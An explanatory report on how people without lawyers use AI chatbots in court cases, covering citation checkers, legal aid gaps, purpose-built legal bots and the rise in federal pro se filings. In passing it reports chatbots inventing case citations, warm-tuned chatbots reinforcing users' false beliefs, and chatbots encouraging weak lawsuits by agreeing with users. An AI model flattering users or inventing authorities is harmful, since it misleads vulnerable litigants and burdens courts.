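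### Free checkers for the public

Several tools now offer to check a whole document. One is cite.review, a free, open-source site that Chang built because many similar products are paid and closed (*FAQ*). People can also connect several popular AI assistants to CourtListener, so that the assistants look up cases there instead of relying on memory.

Two master's students at Georgia Tech built another free tool, mainly for lawyers. It extracts the citations from a document and checks whether each case is real and supports the text. According to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), the team tried it on 26 court filings with false citations, and it takes about eight minutes per document. The announcement does not give the tool's accuracy.

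LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a journalist's test of CiteCheck AI, a partly free product from LawDroid, where Nori works. The tool caught the fake citations but also marked some real ones as invalid because of differences in style. It rejected one case because the citation abbreviated "United States Department of Justice". The journalist preferred a tool that errs on the side of caution, which makes sense for an experienced legal writer who can see at once that the two names mean the same thing. An unrepresented person may not be sure. The tool also doesn't check statutes, so it would miss most of the errors that researchers have found in answers about everyday law.

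This was one person's trial, and LawDroid may have improved the product since. No published study appears to compare the free checkers or test whether people without legal training file fewer false citations when they use one.

### Canada's free database

Checking that a case exists is easier in Canada. The country's law societies, which regulate lawyers, maintain CanLII, a free nonprofit database that covers courts in every province and territory and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. In a 2025 decision that Liu and colleagues quote, Ontario's human rights tribunal said that finding out whether AI-cited cases exist takes only "a simple search on CanLII". A US litigant who searches a free database and finds nothing still doesn't know whether the case is fake, so an American court can't reasonably assume that a simple search is enough.

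The tribunal's decision also has a citation that doesn't depend on a commercial publisher. In 2025 HRTO 2715, the first number is the year, the letters stand for the tribunal, and the last number identifies the decision. Its paragraphs are numbered, so anyone with a free copy can find the exact passage. A similar system across the United States would solve much of the problem with page numbers and Westlaw numbers.

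But CanLII makes only the first few checks easy. A person still has to read the case to learn whether it supports the argument. According to Liu and colleagues, CanLII also bars automated access, so free checking software can't use it. Even professionals make errors. Mach (2026), in *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*, reports on inaccurate citations in decisions by Canadian judges, which their court has promised to review.

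### Would free access be enough?

Wider free access to court opinions would help litigants, courts and the people who build citation-checking software. The opinions are already in the public domain, so the main obstacles are collecting them and giving them stable numbers. Liu and colleagues want free access to all case law, and official versions that anyone can cite.

Congress is considering a more limited step, the Open Courts Act of 2026, which would replace the federal courts' filing systems and end PACER fees, according to Mullin (2026), in *Court Records Should Be Free*. Mullin works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports the bill. Supporters point out that PACER brought in $154.1 million in 2025, while Reitman cites a 2017 estimate that storing and delivering its data would cost about $227,000 a year. That estimate does not cover the courts' other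 computer systems. The coming fee increase will help pay for a new computer system, according to U.S. Courts' *Temporary Fee Increase Effective Jan. 1, 2027*.

The bill would do little for people facing evictions and debt suits, because most of those cases are in state courts. Free access also can't help where judges never wrote opinions. People like Ana would probably benefit most from complete, free collections of state appeal decisions, with a citator to show which are still good law.

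None of this helps someone who doesn't know that AI citations need checking, and improving CourtListener won't change that. Courts have found that people without lawyers are often unaware that AI can invent cases. Even people who know the risk don't always check. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, apologized to a bankruptcy court for AI-invented citations.

Liu and colleagues want courts to warn people in the guides they already publish, and to include instructions and tools for checking citations. They give the example of a December 2024 New Jersey guide that doesn't mention AI. Thomson Reuters reports that courts are trying to help people use AI without endorsing any product, so recommending a particular tool may be awkward. A warning also works only if people read it before they file.

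Automatic checks would help people who never see a warning. The Princeton team suggests that chatbot companies build citation checking into their free-tier models, and that courts screen documents when people file them. A chatbot could look up every case before showing its answer and list any it couldn't find. That would catch many invented citations. It would help less with real cases that the chatbot has misunderstood, and could make people trust those citations more.

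## People without lawyers and the help they use

In most American debt and eviction cases, the plaintiff has a lawyer and the defendant doesn't. Legal aid offices turn away about half of the eligible people who ask for help, and many others never ask. Some of these people now use chatbots, but it is not yet clear whether this helps them. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, Sargeant (2026) reviewed UK and international research and found no study that measured whether an AI tool had changed the outcome of people's legal problems. Trials of help from human lawyers come closer to an answer, but their results are mixed.

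### Who goes to court without a lawyer

National figures usually come from a study by the National Center for State Courts (2015). It covered 925,344 civil cases that courts in ten urban counties closed between July 2012 and June 2013, about 5 percent of all state civil cases. At least one side had no lawyer in 76 percent of the cases. Plaintiffs had lawyers in 92 percent of cases and defendants in only 26 percent.

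*The Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts* (Hannaford-Agor, 2019) used the same records and found that even fewer defendants had lawyers in routine cases.

| Type of case | Plaintiffs with a lawyer | Defendants with a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Debt collection | 98% | 16% |
| Landlord-tenant | 80% | 16% |
| Small claims | 80% | 13% |

States set up small claims courts so that people could sue without a lawyer, but most plaintiffs in those courts had one. The center's researchers suspect that debt collectors now bring many of their smaller cases there.

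Many defendants would not hire a lawyer even if they could afford one. Three-quarters of the judgments in the 2015 study were for less than $5,200, and a lawyer could easily cost more than that. For these people, the realistic alternatives to a free chatbot are a friend, a web search, the court's self-help center or nothing.

Among defendants who lost by default, only 7 percent had a lawyer, compared with 40 percent of those who settled. This gap doesn't prove that lawyers prevent defaults, because someone who ignores a lawsuit has no reason to hire a lawyer. Tenants also have little time to find help, since three-quarters of landlord-tenant cases ended within six weeks.

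The study left out family cases, in which often neither side has a lawyer. *Pro Se Parties In Colorado's State Courts* (2016), a blog post summarizing official statistics, reports that 75 percent of people who filed family cases in fiscal year 2015 and 75 percent of those who responded had no lawyer. Neither side had one in about 67 percent of cases, which implies that at least one side lacked a lawyer in about 83 percent (75 + 75 − 67). The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* warns that these rates can be measured in several ways, so one state's rate may not be comparable with another's.

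A chatbot's mistakes may therefore go unnoticed more often in family cases. In an eviction, the landlord's lawyer may notice when a tenant's chatbot has misstated the law. In a custody dispute between two parents without lawyers, both may miss the mistake, and then only the judge or court staff can catch it.

All these figures are more than ten years old. SRLN's *How Many SRLs?* (2019), a brief on counting self-represented litigants, explains that courts must customize their case-management software to use the standard counting method, and few find this easy. Researchers writing in 2026, including Lou and Shin, still rely on the 2015 study for state courts. Lou and Shin also report that 98 percent of tenants in New York eviction cases had no lawyer in 2013, but the report they cite dates from 2010. New York City has since passed a law to provide lawyers to low-income tenants facing eviction,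 so the figure is out of date there whichever year it describes. Elsewhere, the share of defendants without lawyers may have changed much less.

### How far legal aid reaches

*The Justice Gap* (Slosar, 2022), a Legal Services Corporation report on people who can't pay for a lawyer, draws on a late-2021 survey of more than 5,000 adults, including 2,003 from households with incomes at or below 125 percent of the federal poverty line. Of the problems that seriously affected their lives, low-income people sought legal help for only 25 percent and got no legal help or not enough for 92 percent.

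The 92 percent figure combines people who got no legal help with people who got some but needed more. It covers only problems that substantially affected someone's life, many of which never reached a court. Legal Services Corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed*, an announcement of its budget request for 2027, applies the figure to civil legal problems in general. The announcement still calls the 2021 survey the corporation's most recent.

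Cost was a common obstacle but not the only one. People with incomes at least four times the poverty line also went without enough help for 78 percent of their serious problems. They had sought legal help for only 32 percent of those problems, even though most were confident they could find and afford a lawyer.

People who ask for legal aid often don't get it. For four weeks in 2021, every organization funded by the Legal Services Corporation recorded its requests for help. The organizations turned away 49 percent of eligible requests and could fully resolve only 56 percent of the problems they took on. Overall, 71 percent of eligible requests received no help or too little (49 percent, plus 44 percent of the remaining 51). The corporation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* gives the same 49 percent figure, equating it to nearly two million eligible applicants.

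Others earn too much to apply. In 2026, the income limit was $19,950 for a person living alone and $41,250 for a family of four in most of the country. If Ana lived alone and earned $25,000 a year, she would not qualify under the normal limit.

Legal aid groups also provide much of the general information that people might otherwise seek from a chatbot. According to Legal Services Corporation's *New LSC report shows rise in cases involving domestic violence*, they gave legal education or information to nearly 1.4 million people in 2025 and closed more than 771,000 cases. A chatbot could provide some of that information, but it cannot appear in court for someone.

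### How many people ask a chatbot about a legal problem

The most useful survey, reported in *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, comes from the UK. The legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of them (16.3 percent) had asked a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26 percent among people aged 18 to 24 and 10 percent among those aged 55 to 64.

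Only 6 percent of these chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. On average they consulted 3.7 sources, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. About 34 percent had sought a solicitor's advice, against 45 percent of other people with disputes, but chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have contacted Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. Comparing a chatbot with no help at all would therefore misdescribe most of the people in this survey. That comparison might better fit an American tenant with ten days to respond, but we don't have an equivalent survey of tenants to check.

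The users were also more likely to be male and employed than people who hadn't used a chatbot. In JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), the charity's deputy legal director, Ellen Lefley, warned that AI was not helping the most excluded people and could make inequality worse. If that pattern holds elsewhere, some of the people with the fewest alternatives aren't exposed to chatbot errors because they don't use chatbots, but they may still end up worse off compared with people who do.

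The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and matched the sample to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. People who join such a site are comfortable online, so the true rate of chatbot use may be lower than the 7 percent (233 users) found in the JUSTICE survey. But that result is close to the one from an earlier, nationally representative UK survey, cited by Sargeant. In that survey, from late 2024, about 8 percent of people had used a chatbot for guidance on matters such as legal disputes or tax.

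American figures on legal use are weaker. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use AI chatbots and roughly a quarter use them every day. The Next Web (2026) reports from the same February survey of 5,119 adults that ChatGPT was the most popular chatbot, used by 44 percent of adults, followed by Gemini at 24 percent and Microsoft Copilot at 17 percent, while 6 percent had used Claude. A fifth of chatbot users had sought medical advice, but the article gives no figure for legal advice.

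*Survey* (Hollenbeck, 2026) reports a much higher number, with 65 percent of Americans having used a chatbot for legal help. It was written for Rev, which sells transcription and AI tools to law firms. The figure is hard to believe because Pew found that only 49 percent of adults use chatbots for anything.

The surveys also don't show whether people without lawyers use worse tools. JUSTICE's published results don't identify which users paid for a chatbot or divide users by income, and none of the surveys links free-tier use to evictions, debt suits or custody cases. Most people who can't afford a lawyer probably use a free model, but that is an inference from their finances. In a test of 2023 models that Sargeant describes, law clinic staff put questions about English law to four chatbots, and the paid version of ChatGPT gave substantially better answers than the free tools. The size of that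 gap could be quite different today.

### What people ask and what they do with the answers

Of the 233 chatbot users in the UK survey, 77 shared their conversations with the researchers. Even a small collection of real chatbot questions is valuable, because Curran and colleagues had used Reddit posts as a substitute in their accuracy tests. People asked about deposits, refunds, dismissals and bailiffs. Some wanted a template for a letter, and others pasted in a draft and asked for better wording. One person copied in an email from their lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language".

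These tasks carry different risks. A chatbot that knows little law can't do much harm by rewriting a complaint to a shop in plainer English, but it can do a lot by giving a tenant the wrong deadline for responding to a lawsuit. We therefore can't learn much from a single figure for legal use about how many people depend on a chatbot for facts that, if wrong, could lose them a case.

Some people also wanted reassurance. One was scared about a court process, and another felt "lost and powerless" about possibly losing a job. JUSTICE points to evidence that chatbots trained to be warm make more mistakes and are more likely to reinforce false beliefs. People who most need reassurance may therefore get less reliable advice.

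Kuk and Harašta, whose 2025 study Sargeant summarizes, analyzed a larger set of 3,847 questions from the Czech Republic, which 1,252 people had put to a legal help tool built on GPT-4. About 70 percent of the questions gave no facts about the person's situation. Only 3.4 percent gave the facts, asked something specific and said what kind of answer the person wanted. This is good evidence for Lou and Shin's complaint that tests of legal AI use much tidier questions than ordinary people ask.

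In a 2024 study by Hagan, which Sargeant also describes, fifteen US adults used Google's Bard chatbot to respond to a fictional eviction notice. Their average trust in the tool rose from 2.7 to 4.2 on a six-point scale, although some of its answers included invented cases or referrals to organizations in the wrong place, which the participants didn't notice. Seven planned to use the answer as a starting point and check it elsewhere. Four wanted a definite answer and picked out details, sometimes without checking them. Two would have sent the chatbot's text straight to the landlord as a statement of their rights.

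The group was small, fairly well off and confident with technology, so the proportions mean little. People facing a real eviction might also check more carefully than people in an exercise. Still, about half the participants intended to check, which suggests they were not simply gullible. It is unclear whether they would have succeeded.

### Trials of help from lawyers

Randomized trials of human legal help show that more help doesn't always produce better results, which gives some reason to question the claim that flawed help beats none. D. James Greiner, Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy ran two of the best-known trials in Massachusetts eviction cases. Tenants in both trials could get limited help, such as assistance with court forms or a lawyer for the day at the courthouse. A lottery decided which tenants were also offered full representation.

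In a trial in a district court, about two-thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer to represent them kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. In cases where money was the main issue, tenants with the offer gained an average of 9.4 months' rent in payments or waived debt, compared with 1.9 months for the others. In another trial, in a specialized housing court, the offer made no statistically significant difference. The trials differed in the court, in how the legal aid groups found and chose tenants, and in how hard the lawyers fought, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

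A chatbot is closer to the limited help that every tenant in these trials could get. The district court result suggests that such help can be a poor substitute for a lawyer. But the trials had no group without any help, so they can't show whether limited help was better than nothing.

Jessica Steinberg, a law professor, compared tenants who had no help, help with their court papers, or full representation in a 2011 study of evictions in San Mateo County, California. Tenants who had help with their papers tended to file stronger ones than those with no help, but they kept their homes hardly more often. Tenants with full representation did much better than either group. Steinberg did not assign tenants at random, so those who sought help may have had harder cases. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about judging AI by the quality of the filings it produces. Several judges have praised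 the clearer filings they now receive from people without lawyers, but those people may not be winning any more often.

Help can also have drawbacks. Greiner and Pattanayak randomly offered representation by Harvard law students to people in disputes over unemployment benefits. About 76 percent of those with the offer won, compared with 72 percent of those without it, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The offer also delayed decisions by about two weeks, which matters to someone waiting for benefits. Many of the people without an offer found a representative elsewhere, which probably made the difference smaller.

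A Philadelphia trial gives more support to people who are hopeful about AI. In 2019, Degnan, Ferriss, Greiner and Sandefur published results for low-income people who wanted a divorce. Some got access to a volunteer lawyer, while others got little beyond referrals to self-help resources. Eighteen months later, people with access to a lawyer were several times as likely to have divorced. Many of these divorces involved little for a judge to decide, and the main obstacle was a long series of forms and procedural steps, which a reliable chatbot might help people complete. The trial also suggests that the self-help available at the time wasn't enough for many people.

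### Chatbots built for legal problems

Several organizations have built chatbots that answer from a fixed set of legal materials. People's Law School, a nonprofit in British Columbia, runs Beagle+, which covers everyday problems such as housing, employment and family law. Its developers first tried it on 42 difficult questions, and it got about 70 percent right. After improving its instructions and content, they reported more than 99 percent accuracy across 5,300 conversations lawyers had reviewed.

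The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the developers chose the 42 questions for their difficulty and the later conversations came from a much broader set. The developers also did the measuring. Even so, 99 percent would mean no more than about 53 faulty conversations out of 5,300, a far lower rate than researchers have found when testing general chatbots on everyday law. Runyon (2025), in *Chatbots for justice*, advises organizations planning a similar tool to set aside at least 30 percent of one employee's time for content and review, and 30 percent of another's for technical work. This is ongoing work, though it adds up to less than one full-time job.

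JusticeBot, which helps people with landlord-tenant disputes in Quebec, asks users set questions and shows them similar past cases. It doesn't generate its own text, so it can't invent a case. People have used it more than 20,000 times. In surveys, 63 percent of users felt they understood their situation better, 66 percent felt they understood their next steps, and 89 percent would recommend it. These answers are encouraging, but the surveys don't show whether tenants won more often, and Hagan's participants also grew more confident while missing errors.

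A tool can also fail because people don't use it. In 2020, the UK Ministry of Justice tested a chatbot about arrangements for children after a separation. It had 1,121 visitors in 12 days. Only 26 percent of them started a conversation, and 15 percent of those, about 44 people, continued past the first exchange. Users soon noticed how little the chatbot could do, and the ministry dropped it. This was before ChatGPT, and current chatbots hold a conversation far better. But a court that builds a narrow, careful tool may still lose people to a general chatbot that answers any question.

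Accuracy can also vary between users. Justice Connect, an Australian charity, used AI to sort requests for free legal help and send them to the right team. In a 2021 study that Sargeant describes, Mistica and colleagues rated the tool's performance on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.671 overall but 0.540 for older people, and the difference remained even in the areas of law it handled best. It was weakest on the kinds of problem with the fewest training examples, and an average score alone would not have shown either result.

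The closest thing to a randomized trial of AI in legal help involves Caddy, a tool for staff at Citizens Advice, a network of British charities. Caddy uses the charity's own guidance to draft answers to clients' questions. The trial randomly assigned each adviser's question either to Caddy or to a supervisor, who would have handled it before Caddy was introduced. The government team that helped build Caddy has published only selected results, which cover the advisers' experience but not what happened to the clients. It has not published the sample size or the method of analysis. Citizens Advice had nevertheless introduced Caddy in six local offices and planned to expand it nationally in 2026.

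### Alaska's probate assistant

Alaska's courts have gone further than most in building a chatbot for the public. The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) answers questions about probate, the process of transferring a dead person's property. The National Center for State Courts gave the project an initial grant, and LawDroid built the software. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) reports that the team expected the work to take three months, but it took more than fifteen.

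The main problem was false answers. The developers had told AVA to use only the court system's probate documents, but it still drew on other material. When a tester asked where to find legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, although Alaska has no law school. Early versions also offered so many condolences that grieving users found them irritating, so the team removed the condolences.

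To check AVA's accuracy, the team wrote 91 questions, such as which form to use to transfer a dead relative's car. Staff had to judge every answer, and do it again after each change. This took too long, so they cut the list to 16 questions, according to NBC News, or 15, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. The shorter list included questions AVA had got wrong, complicated questions and questions people were likely to ask often.

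A test this short can't show that a chatbot is safe. A chatbot that correctly answers 16 out of 16 randomly chosen questions could still have a true error rate as high as 17 percent, because a chatbot with that error rate would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. For 91 correct answers out of 91, the same calculation gives a limit of about 3 percent. Alaska's team deliberately included hard questions, so its test was tougher than a random one of the same length, but it still left out most of what a user might ask.

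Running AVA costs very little. Under one setup, 20 questions cost about 11 cents, so 1,000 would cost $5.50. The project mostly took staff time, and the team expects to keep testing as AI companies replace the underlying models. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, had hoped AVA could listen to a person's situation and guide them through it, as the staff of Alaska's self-help center do. By January 2026 she no longer thought it could. "It was just so very labor-intensive to do this," she told NBC News.

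AVA launched that month. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page says the assistant covers only probate estates in Alaska, doesn't give legal advice and can't review documents. Each answer links to the court web pages it came from, which users are told to check. The court keeps transcripts and may invite outside organizations to audit them. Sargeant found no published final evaluation or accuracy results.

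The project shows how much work it takes to make a chatbot dependable in one area of law in one state, but it doesn't show that general chatbots are worse than no help. Alaska's team aimed for 100 percent accuracy because Marz thought wrong or incomplete answers could do real harm to people who acted on them. Someone with no other source of help might still reasonably accept a less accurate tool.

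### What courts tell people about AI

Alaska's courts also tried to write advice for people who use general chatbots. Butler (2026), in *When courts meet GenAI*, describes how the team first planned a traffic-light system to sort uses of AI by risk. They dropped it after several drafts because the same use could be safe in one situation and risky in another, and any example could sound like a product endorsement.

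They decided to train staff instead. Clerks, librarians and self-help center workers now have guidance on what to say when someone brings in a chatbot's answer or a draft it wrote. The suggested reply begins, "Many people are exploring AI tools right now." The staff member then explains why court papers need extra care and points the person to the court's own materials. The guidance also tells staff to assume the person has made an honest effort, even if the draft is badly wrong.

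This approach has an advantage over a printed warning because a clerk can respond to the actual document. Most participants in Hagan's study ignored or resisted the chatbot's warnings about its limits. But a clerk can help only people who contact the court before their deadline, and Butler notes that many courts have no contact with a litigant until the litigant files something.

### A trial that would answer the question

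None of this research compares the case outcomes of people who use a free general chatbot with those of similar people who don't. The Massachusetts trials tested help from lawyers. The developers of Beagle+, JusticeBot and AVA measured accuracy or satisfaction, and their tools are more limited and more carefully supervised than ChatGPT. The UK survey shows who uses chatbots, but chatbot users also seek more help of every kind, so simply comparing their outcomes with other people's would be misleading.

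Researchers could run a randomized trial with people facing debt suits in a large court such as Los Angeles's, where only 6 percent of defendants respond. They could randomly choose whom to encourage to use a chatbot, though they couldn't stop the others from using one, and about half of adults already do. One group would get a postcard reminding them of the deadline. Another would get the same reminder with instructions for asking a free chatbot about the case, and a third would get the reminder with contact details for the court's self-help center. The first group is needed for comparison because a reminder alone might prompt some people to respond.

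The researchers would compare everyone in each group, including the people who ignored their postcards. Court records would show who responded on time, who lost by default and how much each person had to pay. Comparing the chatbot group with the reminder group would test whether a chatbot is better than no extra help, and comparing it with the self-help group would test whether a chatbot is better than the free help courts already provide.

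Such a trial would have to be large. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that respond to the lawsuit. Suppose that using a chatbot doubles a person's chance of responding, from 6 to 12 percent. If everyone followed the instructions, about 350 people per group would be enough. If the postcard led only one person in five to use a chatbot, the group's response rate would rise to 7.2 percent, and the researchers would need about 6,700 people per group. A court with many thousands of debt cases a year could run a study of that size.

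Steinberg's study suggests that responding is only the first step, so the researchers would also need the final results of the cases. They should also ask lawyers to read a sample of the court papers without knowing which group each came from. To measure the burden on others, they could record how long court staff and opposing lawyers spend on each case.

Court records wouldn't show why someone had missed a deadline. A legal aid office could investigate the reasons with a smaller trial among the people it has to turn away. Staff could ask each person what they planned to do next, then randomly offer some of them help getting started with a free chatbot. With permission, researchers could read the conversations for wrong deadlines and other serious errors. They could also check separately on people who had planned to visit a self-help center, since they are the most likely to lose good help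 by relying on a chatbot.

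## What has happened to federal cases filed without a lawyer

People without lawyers filed about 41,500 civil cases in federal court in fiscal year 2025, up from an average of about 23,200 a year before ChatGPT. Two large studies from 2026 link the rise to AI, although neither can prove that AI caused it. Critics point to household debt and weaker federal enforcement instead. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, so it is a poor guide to what is happening to tenants and debtors, who are usually defendants in state courts.

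### How large the rise is

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analyzes more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005. It excludes prisoners' cases and mass litigation, such as thousands of claims over one faulty product.

| Fiscal year (ends September 30) | Cases filed without a lawyer | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022, average | 23,210 | About 11% |
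| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million filings, counting only plaintiffs without lawyers. Their share rose from 11.33 percent before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, to 16.94 percent after it, and reached 22.3 percent in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025. The trend steepened from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to about 3, with no clear jump at the release, as one might expect if people were gradually learning to use a new tool. The rise remained after Cohen-Sasson accounted for the pandemic and for differences between courts and types of case. The two studies draw mostly on the same court records, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

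Some of these people might have hired a lawyer if they hadn't had a chatbot, but neither study found a clear sign of this. Shah and Levy report that federal courts received about 31,170 more civil cases in fiscal year 2025 than in an average year before AI. Cases without a lawyer accounted for 18,280 of the increase, so cases with lawyers must have grown too. Cohen-Sasson, who compared different periods, found a 3 percent fall in cases with lawyers. A small shift away from lawyers would be hard to see in either total.

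The growth is almost entirely among plaintiffs. Shah and Levy counted 39,167 cases in 2025 in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer, up from an average of 19,705 a year between 2015 and 2022. Cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

The change also varied by type of case. In civil rights cases, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 28 to 36 percent, according to Cohen-Sasson. In a mixed group called "other statutory" cases, it rose from 11 to 20 percent. The share hardly changed in intellectual property cases and fell in Social Security and immigration cases.

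Shah and Levy divided 86 types of case into "simple" and "complex" and found that nearly all of the growth was in the simple ones. They think this fits an AI explanation, because a chatbot can help more with writing a complaint than with years of evidence and expert witnesses. But they sorted the cases by how often people had gone without a lawyer before AI, not by how hard the law was, so the growth was largest where people already often represented themselves.

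### The Vermont immigration cases

Chatbots can lead to more lawsuits by people without lawyers. Vermont's federal court used to receive about 45 such cases a year, but in fiscal year 2024 it received 1,121. Nearly all of the increase came from immigrants asking the court to order the immigration agency to decide their long-delayed applications. Applicants had shared instructions online for drafting these requests with AI and filing them in Vermont, where the court is small and works quickly.

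The writer of one popular Reddit guide asked Microsoft Copilot for a draft, then paid a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to review it. "I knew just AI wasn't enough," the writer explained. This was a sensible way to use a chatbot, because the applicants had a specific complaint and wanted one simple thing, and a cheap review by a lawyer could catch the worst mistakes.

Shah and Levy class these immigration cases as complex because few people used to file them alone. The label can therefore mislead readers about what a person can do with a chatbot. Vermont is too small to explain the national trend, since removing it lowers the national share by less than half a percentage point. In all but six states, more people filed without a lawyer in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

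### More activity in each case

To estimate the burden on courts, Shah and Levy counted docket entries. A docket is a court's official list of everything that happens in a case, and each motion, reply, judge's order and hearing date gets an entry. Their count covered 54 of the 94 federal trial courts, which together handle about 80 percent of the cases filed without lawyers.

By spring 2025, cases filed without a lawyer were producing 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The average case had 23.3 entries instead of 16.9, a rise of 38 percent, so the number of cases per court must have grown by about 87 percent (2.58 divided by 1.38 is 1.87). The growth in entries per case was almost entirely in the simple types.

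This is the best large-scale evidence for the view that courts and opponents bear the burden of AI's effects. It fits defense lawyers' accounts that people with chatbots file more motions. But an entry can be a one-line scheduling order or a hundred-page motion, so a 158 percent rise in entries doesn't mean 158 percent more work. Entries also rose by 23 percent in cases with lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

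So far, courts have closed about the same share of these cases within 180 days as they did before the pandemic. Judges and their staff may be working harder, or many of the additional entries may take little time. Shah and Levy plan to study the time between filings, which might help distinguish between these explanations.

### How many complaints contain AI text

A rise in filings after ChatGPT's release doesn't show that the people filing used it. Shah and Levy therefore took 200 complaints, the documents that start lawsuits, from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that looks for AI-written text. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1 percent of those from 2023, 3.5 percent from 2024, 10.5 percent from 2025 and 18 percent from early 2026.

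Shah and Levy state that this sample of 1,600 documents includes complaints from people with and without lawyers. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critical commentary, mistakenly describes all of them as filings by people without lawyers. The sample probably has too few complaints from people without lawyers, because it comes from a public archive to which lawyers, journalists and researchers contribute most of the documents.

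So 18 percent is not the share of unrepresented people who used AI. Their share is higher if they use it more than lawyers do. The 18 percent also comes from only 36 of 200 complaints, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 13 to 24 percent.

### How Cohen-Sasson flagged AI drafting

Cohen-Sasson examined only complaints by people without lawyers. There were 12,842 of them, filed between fiscal years 2018 and 2025, all in civil rights and other statutory cases. Instead of a commercial detector, he used three features that other researchers have linked to AI writing:

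- The sentences are similar in length.
- The complaint uses many words that AI models favor.
- The vocabulary is varied, with few repeated words in any short stretch of text.

Each complaint gets a rank from 0 to 1 on each of the three features, with higher ranks for text that looks more like AI. A complaint is flagged if its ranks add up to more than 2.25, an average above 0.75. For example, a complaint with ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 would total 2.3 and be flagged.

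Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of older complaints that the same test flagged. The flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely, but by only 4.3 points among those written on a court's standard form. He had expected a smaller rise there because a form leaves less room for a chatbot's prose.

He also checked the flag in several ways. The flagged share rose along with ChatGPT's user numbers, but this is weak support because many things rose in those years. Better support comes from how often the three features appear together. Before ChatGPT, complaints with all three were 1.3 times as common as they would be if the features were unrelated, and afterward they were 2.6 times as common. None of the checks used complaints known to be AI-written. Some flagged complaints are surely by people who write that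 way themselves, and some unflagged ones come from people who used a chatbot for research or rewrote its draft.

Among freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, the flagged ones differed from the rest in several ways.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed by the court | 61.1% | 53.6% |
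| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, if there was a judgment for either side | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The result on first appearances counts against the idea that AI mainly helps habitual litigants file more. But "first" means only that the name had not appeared before in this sample, so the person may have sued elsewhere. Cohen-Sasson didn't check whether the citations were real, so a complaint could score highly by citing cases that don't exist.

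We can learn almost nothing from the difference in win rates. Only 47 flagged cases had a judgment for either side, so the 6.4 percent win rate comes from three wins. One more win would have raised it to 8.5 percent, slightly above the other group's rate. The difference in dismissals is based on 406 flagged cases and 1,911 others, and is too large to be due to chance alone.

### Did AI cause the dismissals?

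The higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI made anyone's complaint worse, partly because AI may have changed which cases people bring. Suppose 100 people would have sued anyway, and courts would have dismissed 54 of their cases. Chatbots then lead another 20 people with weaker claims to sue, and courts dismiss 16 of those cases. The dismissal rate rises from 54 to 58 percent, although none of the original 100 did any worse. The 16 people whose cases were dismissed have lost some time and perhaps the $405 filing fee, while the other four have live cases they would not otherwise have had.

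People with weak cases may also rely on AI more because lawyers have turned them down, but a refusal doesn't always mean a case is weak. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations about suing four universities that had rejected his son. Some didn't want to take on such wealthy opponents, according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Zhong and his son sued with AI's help and have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits.

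Timing could also distort the comparison, because Cohen-Sasson could study only cases that had already ended. If courts dismissed bad cases after four months and other cases settled after fourteen, the records would include both outcomes for complaints filed in early 2023 but might include only the dismissals for complaints filed in spring 2025. Flagged complaints are more likely to be recent because they became more common over time, so their dismissal rate could look higher even if AI made no difference. Cohen-Sasson warns that many recent cases are still open. Shah and Levy reduce this problem by tracking every case for 180 days.

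AI may still have caused some of the harm. Federal judges ask whether a complaint states enough facts to make the claim plausible, and adding citations doesn't supply missing facts. Cohen-Sasson also suspects that chatbots encourage people by agreeing with them. He told Law360 Pulse that AI has removed two things that used to stop weak cases: the effort of writing a complaint and a lawyer's advice not to file it. But he acknowledges that his study can't separate these explanations.

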